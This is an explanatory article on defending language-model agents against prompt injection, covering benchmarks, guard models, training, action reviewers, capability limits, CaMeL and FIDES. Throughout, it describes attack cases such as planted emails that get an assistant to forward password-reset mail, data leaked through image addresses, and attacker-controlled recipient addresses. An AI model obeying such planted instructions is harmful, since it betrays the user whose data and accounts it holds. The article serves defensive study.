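# Deploying prompt-injection defences: delay, cost, false alarms, engineering effort and adoption

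## Prompt injection and the four costs of defending against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a reply. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. If the software only holds conversations, a successful injection mostly produces a bad answer, but it can do more harm if the model can send email, move money or delete files.

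### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that a developer has written and described to the model, such as one that reads the inbox, searches the web or books a hotel. The model cannot run tools itself, so it writes a request (a tool call) that names the function and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function and returns the result to the model.

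When a user asks an email assistant to summarise her unread mail, the software gives the model one block of text, called the context, which holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model answers with a tool call that lists unread messages. The software runs the call and adds the messages to the context. The model uses the enlarged context to produce its next step, such as a call that opens an attachment or the summary itself. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this cycle into six steps. Some agents skip two of them, a lookup in an outside document store and written reasoning before the tool call.

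Now suppose that one of the unread messages comes from a stranger and is addressed to the assistant. The stranger claims that the owner of the inbox wants her password-reset emails forwarded to a given address and then deleted. Willison gives a similar example. The user asked only for a summary, but the model may well forward the emails. The stranger doesn't have to break into the user's account, because the assistant already has permission to forward mail from it.

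The model reads the stranger's message in the same context as the user's request. Developers put separators between the parts, but Wang and colleagues point out that the model still processes everything as a single sequence, with no enforced difference in privilege between a sentence from the user and one from a tool result. People also use these models to follow written instructions, sometimes ones in outside text. A user may ask an agent to work through the to-do list in a colleague's email, or to set up a program as its configuration file directs. A rule to ignore every instruction in outside text would break those tasks. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the same planted message can fail several times and then work.

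A program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's values separately, so that the database never executes the values. Language models have no separate channel for data. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and that defenders can at best hope to make it rarer or less harmful.

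### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who might tell a shop's chatbot to disregard its developer's instructions and offer him a discount. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else, so the victim is an honest user who may never see the text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when most discussion assumed that any hostile prompt came from the user. It describes how an attacker can put text that human readers can't see on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, hide instructions in code that others import, email them to the victim's assistant, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

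Willison separates both from jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into producing content that its maker forbids, such as a recipe for napalm. He complains that developers who confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking tend to dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it puts their own users' data at risk. US government researchers use the term agent hijacking, which the data-catalogue entry *agentdojo inspect* defines as a type of indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Indirect injection is the main threat to agents in products, and the defences in the following sections mostly address it.

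Attackers have begun to try prompt injection outside the laboratory. According to SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a Google study of public web pages in April 2026 found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempted data theft, with malicious attempts up 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The best-known cases are still demonstrations by researchers.

### The lethal trifecta

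Whether an injection can steal anything depends on what the agent can reach. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The email assistant has all three in one tool, because the inbox is private, any stranger can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Other outgoing channels are easy to overlook. If a tool can load an image from a web address, an attacker can have the agent put stolen text into that address and then read it in his server's logs. A link can leak data in the same way if the user clicks it.

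Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers, and two tools that are harmless alone can complete the trifecta together. Willison advises these users to avoid the trifecta altogether.

The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also do damage without leaking data, for example by deleting files or paying a false invoice. A related guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, covers such cases. In SC Media's summary, an agent should do at most two of these: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things in the outside world.

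### How to measure an attack and a defence

In a made-up example, a team tests its email assistant on 100 ordinary tasks, each of which requires reading one email. The assistant completes 80 of them, so its benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when nobody is attacking, is 80%. The team then plants an injection in each of the 100 emails and repeats the tasks. The assistant does what the attacker wanted in 30 runs, so the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 30%.

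Next the team installs a filter that scans every email and withholds the suspicious ones. The filter withholds 4 of the 100 clean emails, so its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it blocks, is 4%. It lets through 10 of the 100 poisoned emails, so its false negative rate, the share of harmful items it misses, is 10%. The agent acts on 3 of those 10, and the attack success rate drops to 3%. This is lower than the false negative rate because an injection that passes the filter must still work on the model. Benign utility also falls a little. The agent would have failed one of the 4 blocked tasks anyway, so it completes 3 fewer than before, or 77.

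Users experience the false positive rate per task, which can be much higher than the rate per email. If a defence has a false positive rate of 1% per email and the errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 emails for each task will hit at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of its tasks.

Overhead is the extra time, tokens or money that a defence adds to a task. If a task takes ten seconds and costs 2 cents without a filter, and takes thirteen seconds and costs 2.5 cents with one, the overhead is 30% in time and 25% in money. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers bill by them. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) count input and output tokens separately. This is useful because a defence can shorten the main model's input while adding output from a second model.

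### AgentDojo

Much of the research reports its figures on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent works on simulated accounts full of made-up data. It has four suites of tasks, which contained the following in the original version.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | A user's request | An attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | Count today's appointments | Send a security code to the attacker |
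| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | Invite a colleague whose address is on her website | Send a phishing link to another colleague |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | Pay a bill stored in a file | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gives 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 security cases. Later papers often give 949, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues do. The difference comes from the Workspace suite, which has 14 attacker goals instead of 6 in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version from the UK's AI Security Institute. The eight extra goals, each paired with 40 user tasks, add 320 cases.

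The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email or the text of a web page. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the framework uses that list to put the injection where the agent will read it. The standard attack text is written as an important message from the user. It includes the model's name and an instruction to carry out the attacker's goal before returning to the original task. After the run, ordinary code compares the accounts with their earlier state to check, for example, whether the email was sent or the money moved. An LLM judge is a full language model asked to decide whether an input or action is safe or, in this case, whether an attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code instead because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

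The benchmark measures benign utility, attack success rate and utility under attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack left no side effects, a condition that Bhagwatkar and colleagues omit.

An attack success rate of 5% on the current set means that a given attack achieved its goal in about 47 of 949 pairings. It does not measure the chance that a real attacker would succeed against a product, because a real attacker chooses the target and rewrites the message after each failure. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any particular attack. They designed the framework so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to Inspect Evals, the British and American government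 institutes have developed better attacks but have not published them. The 949 pairings also overlap considerably, since they recombine 97 user tasks with 35 attack goals.

A low score may also mean that the model is too weak to carry out the attacker's goal at all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a baseline that checks for this, in which AgentDojo can run each goal as if the user had requested it.

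The utility scores also have faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found tasks that no agent could complete because the injection overwrites content the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill it has to pay. They also found a Slack check that requires exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent fails if it delivers the right message and another one. They released a corrected version.

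The choice of tasks is harder to correct. Wang and colleagues argue that the common benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request spells out in full, and that this makes any defence that discards or isolates outside text look better than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark, has more open-ended shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. According to *StepGuard* (2026), these tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes and include helpful third-party instructions that a good agent should follow.

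### Four costs and three views

A defence can do well on all these security metrics and still never be deployed. Whether a team adopts it depends on four costs: delay, money, harmless work wrongly blocked or degraded, and engineering effort.

A half-second check on every tool call adds six seconds to a task with twelve calls, which matters to a person waiting for an answer but not for an overnight job. Defences also cost money for extra model calls and, in some cases, training. They can damage harmless work without visibly blocking it, as when a filter removes a paragraph from a contract and the summary omits something without the reader noticing. Some also limit harmless work by design. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises architectures whose designers openly give up the agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks in return for safety,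 though he concedes that this trade-off is unpopular. A practitioner writing in SC Media says that pilot projects fail when teams restrict agents until they are useless, but he gives no figures.

Engineering effort is all the work of building and maintaining a defence, from rewriting the agent to setting permissions for every tool. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe a "heavy implementation burden" in systems that isolate the model from untrusted text. They also note that retraining takes considerable resources and may be impossible if the team can reach the model only through its provider's interface.

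People who favour different ways of defending a product weigh these costs differently, and their views fall into three groups. Those who favour filtering and training would screen incoming text with a guard model, a separate, usually small classifier, and train the main model to disregard planted instructions. Those who favour hard limits expect some injections to succeed and want ordinary code outside the model to contain them. One example is information-flow control, which labels data by trustworthiness and secrecy and checks the labels before each tool call. Those who favour review would have an action reviewer, a person or a model, allow or block each tool call before it runs.

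A team can combine defences. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who insist that "the model is never the control". They recommend a policy engine to check every tool call, content filters on what leaves the system, and a human checkpoint for actions with serious consequences.

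## The case for filtering inputs and training the model

A team can add a filter to an existing agent without rebuilding it, because the filter only checks each tool result before the model reads it. Training takes the team even less work, because the company that makes the model does it and the team benefits by switching to a newer version. The agent also keeps its abilities, so it can still read a colleague's to-do list and carry it out, which is hard for an agent cut off from outside text. A filter can add little delay, since it is usually a much smaller model than the agent's and can run alongside it.

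### Marking untrusted text

The cheapest method changes only how the developer lays out the context. In its simplest form, the software puts a delimiter, such as a row of unusual characters, before and after every tool result. The system prompt tells the model to treat anything between the delimiters as data and not to follow instructions found there. If the software generates a new random delimiter for each request, an attacker writing an email can't know which string would close the quoted section.

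A delimiter appears only at the edges of a long document, so some developers mark the whole text. The software might replace every space in an email with a rare symbol, so that the source of each word is marked. It can also encode the text, for example in Base64, which rewrites it as a string of letters and digits. A planted instruction then never appears in the context as an ordinary sentence. Encoding uses more tokens, though, and the model has to decode the string to use it, which weaker models do with mistakes.

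Microsoft calls this family of methods spotlighting. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, the company combines it with hardened system prompts and its own input filter, Prompt Shields.

Like ordinary separators, these marks are only a clue that the model may ignore. A language model weighs all parts of its context against one another when it produces the next word. Wang and colleagues describe injection as a competition for that weight, in which a planted passage draws it away from the system prompt. The marks are more text in the same competition, and they work better if the model has been trained in what they mean.

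### Guard models

A guard model scores each piece of text for how likely it is to be an attack. Many are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a family of small Microsoft language models that classify text rather than generate it. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower set of examples, in this case passages labelled "harmless" or "malicious". Protect AI, a security company, released a DeBERTa detector for prompt injection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

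These detectors read at most 512 tokens at a time, or a little under 400 English words. The software therefore cuts a long email or web page into segments and scores each one, in parallel if the hardware allows. For each segment, the guard model produces two raw numbers, h for "harmless" and m for "malicious". A standard formula, eᵐ / (eᵐ + eʰ), converts them into the probability of an attack. For example, h = 0 and m = 2 give a probability of about 0.88. The software usually takes the highest segment score as the score for the document.

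The operator chooses a threshold. The filter would flag this document at 0.5 but not at 0.9. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The operator also decides which sources to scan and whether the software responds to an alarm by withholding the document, cutting out the suspicious segment, stopping the task or asking the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses automated checks called probes to scan tool results. When a probe finds something that looks like an injection, the software adds a warning to the model's context but still passes the content on.

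*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide the delay by sending the web page to the agent and the guard model at the same time. The guard model normally finishes while the agent is still working out its next step. If the guard model has approved the page, the software carries out the step. Otherwise, the software asks the user whether to continue and ends the task if she refuses.

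Small detectors' results depend heavily on what they have to detect. Chen and colleagues tested several guard models on 1,000 synthetic web pages, half of them with planted instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught only 13 of the 500 poisoned pages. Its predecessor, Prompt Guard 1, caught 467, but its precision of 53.6% means that it also flagged about 405 of the 500 clean pages. The choice of planted text probably explains part of Prompt Guard 2's low detection rate. The researchers used ordinary requests from a public collection of instructions, while Meta trained the model to flag text that openly tries to override earlier instructions. An injected request to forward an email may contain no such text.

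Chen and colleagues trained a larger guard model that also takes the user's request and a screenshot as input, and writes out its reasoning before classifying a page. The version with 8 billion parameters caught 492 of the 500 poisoned pages and flagged no clean ones. The test was favourable because the model's training pages came from the same generator. The model still caught over 90% of attacks from other research groups on average. But it is roughly ninety times the size of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, so it loses some of the low running cost that made filtering attractive.

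### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Model makers can also train the main model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers named this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's request, then anything a tool returns. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

To train this behaviour, the model maker first collects or generates conversations in which a low-ranked source contains an instruction. In some, the instruction conflicts with the user's request. For example, the user wants an email summarised, and the email contains an instruction to forward her mail. The correct answer is the one the model would have given without that instruction. In other conversations, the instruction serves the request, as with the setup steps in a program's manual, and the correct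 answer follows it. Without examples of this second kind, the model would learn to ignore every instruction in outside text.

The model maker then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. It can train the model to imitate good answers, or let it attempt whole tasks and reward runs that finish the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. New attacks that succeed against the trained model can go into the next round of training. Training makes the model less likely to obey an attacker's instructions in an email, but nothing in the software prevents it from doing so.

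The results were poor for some time. Chen and colleagues cite attack success rates above 80% in many cases against web agents protected by fine-tuning or defensive system prompts.

### Gains between model versions

The best evidence that newer models resist injection better comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model in July 2026. The card compares Opus 5 with Claude Opus 4.8, whose card is only two months older. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Professional attackers wrote the injections for the browser test. All figures below are for models that reason at length before they answer.

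| Test | Scenarios and attempts at each | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% (probes) |
| Computer use through the screen | 14 × 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% (probes) |
| Web browsing | 129 × 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% (probes and action reviewer) |

Changing the model cut the attack success rate by a factor of eight to thirteen, and a product team would have needed to do little more than select the new version. The probes helped less consistently, removing about two thirds of the successful attacks on both models in coding but a little over a quarter of those on Opus 4.8 in computer use.

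Newer or more capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released shortly before Opus 5, followed planted instructions in 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. On a benchmark that Anthropic built with Gray Swan, other developers and the British and American government institutes, an attacker with 15 tries had a 20.0% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 20.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.5, and 2.0% for Opus 5.

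That benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the two institutes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model resisted all of them.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four labs in June 2026 and found that they do not publish the same tests. The ranking of models can also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures for indirect injection as 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, another version of the same model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Luna did much worse than Sol, with 43.9% against 20.0% within 15 tries.

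In December 2026 Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where attacks succeeded within 15 tries in 2.3% of cases, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run. Another downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A team that hosts such a model for price or privacy therefore needs a guard model more, because it can't count on the gains that customers of Google or Anthropic have seen.

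### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Few tests compare agents from different companies both with and without an action reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were current on 17 July 2026. The firm wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and withheld them from Anthropic. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. The firm ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model.

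| Agent and setting | Model | Action reviewer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, permission checks off | Anthropic's latest models, on average | No | 0.09% |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 19.03% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for training. If the average covers the same three Claude models, 0.09% means 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, with no reviewer to stop a bad tool call. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse even with a reviewer, which cut successful attacks from 137 to 42. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than whether there was a reviewer. The zero in the first row can't be credited to the reviewer alone, because auto mode scans incoming text with probes as well as checking tool calls before they run.

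Anthropic commissioned this evaluation and published the results in an article announcing that its product would use auto mode by default. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. This could bias the comparison against the newer Claude models, because attacks tuned on one Claude model may work better on its successors than on a rival's model. It could also bias it in their favour, because Anthropic may have trained them on the weaknesses that the attacks exploit. Nobody tuned the attacks against the models and reviewers under test, so the figures do not show how well they would withstand an adaptive attack.

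Trajectory Labs built the browser connection that both agents used, and it lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model. The Codex figure may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared on 7 August.

Even with no successful attacks in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent (3 divided by 720, a standard rule for 95% confidence). But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. If each of the 72 scenarios counts only once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be open to attack.

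Absolute attack success rates transfer poorly to other settings. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer succeeded in 19% of attempts here, in 3.1% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark and in 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem for its users but wanted more independent confirmation.

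### Adaptive attacks and the value of a partial defence

The main objection to filtering and training is that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

The gap exists partly because most defences have been tested only against hand-written templates, while 14 of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected use automated search to find effective wording. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system card and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it tests with attackers who learn from their failures.

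Such attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. In the coding test, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts on Opus 5 without safeguards, but with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, it broke 13 of them at least once. The probes reduced this to 4. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for an older model on an older benchmark, with success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

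People who favour filtering and training can accept all this and still defend their approach, because it does not depend on a filter or a trained model stopping every attack. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, says that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking specific cases is getting much better. A lower success rate makes an attacker spend more time and effort on each victim. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

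This argument is more convincing for an attack on one company's private assistant than for a planted web page. An attacker who plants an injection in a public page gets a new attempt each time an agent reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and the injection works 0.2% of the time, about 20 of them will follow it, and no single user has to see a suspicious series of failures.

A partial defence is therefore most useful when another defence can catch what it misses. Suppose that a guard model lets through 10% of injections, the main model follows 1% of those, and an action reviewer misses 10% of the resulting tool calls. If the three fail independently, 1 injection in 10,000 succeeds. Anthropic makes this argument for its probes, which check incoming text, and its action reviewer, which checks outgoing tool calls, because an attack has to get past both. But the failures may not be independent.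 A message that gets past the guard model because it looks like legitimate work may get past the main model and the reviewer for the same reason, and the combined rate would then be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

Within weeks of the Trajectory Labs results, independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). Willison had already concluded from Anthropic's announcement that he wanted to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an injection succeeded.

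## The case for hard limits outside the model

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that any action an agent can take for its user can also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's planted instruction. People who favour hard limits conclude that ordinary code, not the model's judgement, must decide what the agent can do next.

Advocates of hard limits object that filters and training still let some attacks through. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If defences against SQL injection failed that often, he argues, attackers would compromise websites in moments. The study by Nasr and colleagues strengthened his view. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*,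 notes that its human attackers, 500 entrants in a competition with a $20,000 prize, defeated all 12 defences. He does not share the researchers' hope that better testing will soon lead to reliable defences.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies a handful of designs to ten kinds of agent, from a booking assistant to a software engineer. Willison reports that the designs share one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm, such as sending an email or paying a bill. He assumes that anyone whose text a model reads controls everything the model does from then on.

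### Removing capabilities

The simplest limit is to remove one of the agent's capabilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three risky properties within one session (one continuous context). Meta gives examples of how an agent can do without each of the three.

| Property given up | An email assistant | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | An internal coding agent reads only material from known authors |
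| Sensitive systems and private data | Runs in a test environment without the real inbox | A research assistant browses in a sandbox where the user is not logged in to anything |
| Changing things or communicating | Writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft after a person has checked it | A travel assistant asks before it books or pays, and opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |

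If a task needs all three properties in the same session, Meta does not want the agent to run on its own, and asks for a person's approval or another reliable check. An agent can also switch to a different pair of properties partway through. For example, it might research a topic on the open web without any private data, then permanently lose its outgoing connections before it opens the company's internal systems. Even if it picked up a planted instruction on the web, it can no longer send anything to the attacker.

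The email column shows how much a limit of this kind can reduce an assistant's usefulness. An assistant that reads only friends' mail can't handle an enquiry from a new customer, and one without access to the real inbox is useful only for testing. Most people would probably choose the third row and approve some messages themselves. Meta concedes that users may click through a warning without reading it, and that the rule works poorly for background tasks because nobody is there to give approval. The rule also doesn't prevent an injection from putting false information into an answer.

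Willison liked the rule because it covers more than data theft, but he soon found a fault in it, which he noted in an update to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe, and he objects that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and posts on a public forum could publish a scam under its owner's name. A team that follows the rule still has to ask what an attacker could do with the two properties the agent still has.

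OpenAI offers a limit of this kind in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that closes many of the routes by which stolen data could leave. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the setting as deterministic, so the features it disables stay off whatever the model does.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached copies of web pages. No request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't steal text by getting the model to include it in a web address it requests. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, which searches the web at length and writes a report. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or fetch images from the web, and users can't give code written in its Canvas editor network access. They can still upload files and generate images.

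OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes what the setting of that name leaves exposed. Planted instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The setting doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or the user's ability to share a conversation, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Connected apps are another gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators against allowing any write action whose results an attacker might see. For example, an agent could leak data without browsing the web by adding it to a shared document that the attacker can open.

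OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and calls it "not necessary for most users". It later offered the setting on personal accounts too, where a user can turn it off for a single chat. Because Lockdown Mode turns off agent mode, it mostly protects conversations and is of little use to someone who wants an agent to read her email and act on it.

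### Two models and a fixed plan

Another approach keeps all three properties in the system but never gives them all to one model. Willison (2023) describes this approach in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's latest email. His design has a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools.

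Ordinary software passes values between the quarantined model and the privileged model. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then have the software show $email-summary-1 to the user without receiving the summary itself. The quarantined model may well follow a planted instruction, but it can't call tools, and the privileged model, which can, never receives the instruction.

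*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that an injection cannot make such an agent add a tool call. But it can change the contents of the calls the agent already planned to make. In one of the paper's examples, the last step of the agent's plan is to reply to an email. An injection makes the quarantined model quote private notes in the reply, and the agent sends it as planned.

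Researchers at Google DeepMind had found a similar flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return his own address instead. The privileged model can't read the address, so it sends the document to the attacker. Willison acknowledged that his design had this flaw and that he hadn't known about it.

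*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the gap as the difference between control flow and data flow. The Dual LLM pattern protects control flow, which is which tool calls run, in what order and under what conditions, but it does not protect data flow, which is the values that go into those calls and conditions, such as Bob's address.

DeepMind responded with CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which protects both. Willison explains it using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

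1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address in it, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It attaches tags, known as capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, describes two kinds: where the value came from and who may read it.
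3. A value inherits the tags of whatever it came from. A stranger could have written the email, so the email is untrusted, and so is the address that the quarantined model found in it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written for that tool. Reading the last email is always allowed. Sending is allowed if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses. Otherwise the software can ask the user.

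The message can no longer go to an attacker's address without the user's approval. Bob's real address also needs approval if it isn't on the list, because the tags record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar task in which the right message is sent despite an injection. The injection can't change the subject or body, but the recipient's address still counts as untrusted because a model took it from an email.

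The separation also helps with privacy. The company that hosts the privileged model receives the user's request but never the emails. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model may be enough, and it could run on the user's own computer. The design also works for several agents in a chain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an instruction planted in a database. One agent reads the instruction and passes it to the agent that coordinates the work. Both agents receive the text as the output of a tool, so neither lets it alter the plan.

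Some information can still escape. In the example with the private notes, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags like CaMeL's stop the leaking reply whatever the quarantined model does. But an attacker who can see the contents of the refused request can learn about the notes from the refusal, while one who sees only the name of the refused tool learns nothing. A plan's conditions can also leak information. If a plan sends a colleague "yes" only if the notes mention a merger, the message copies no private text, but its arrival reveals that the notes mention one. CaMeL's strict mode tags values according to the conditions they depend on, which should prevent this leak.

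CaMeL's designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through himself.

### How FIDES labels data and checks actions

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control to an agent's ordinary loop. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as most agents do, while the surrounding software tracks what the planner has read. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, writes its program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced the FIDES design, and Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a version for developers.

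Every piece of data has a label with two parts. The integrity part is untrusted if an outsider could have written the data, and trusted otherwise. The confidentiality part is public, private or, for the most sensitive personal data, user identity. The research version can instead list the people who may read an item.

When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive label. Text based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted, and text based on a public and a private source is private. When sources have lists of permitted readers, the software keeps only the people on every list. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

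Microsoft illustrates this with an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. An email from Priya previews the quarterly sales, and one from Marco, who isn't authorised to know the figures yet, asks about them. Once the agent has read both, the people allowed to read anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't send a reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply could go out. The example involves no attacker, which shows that the check can also prevent honest mistakes.

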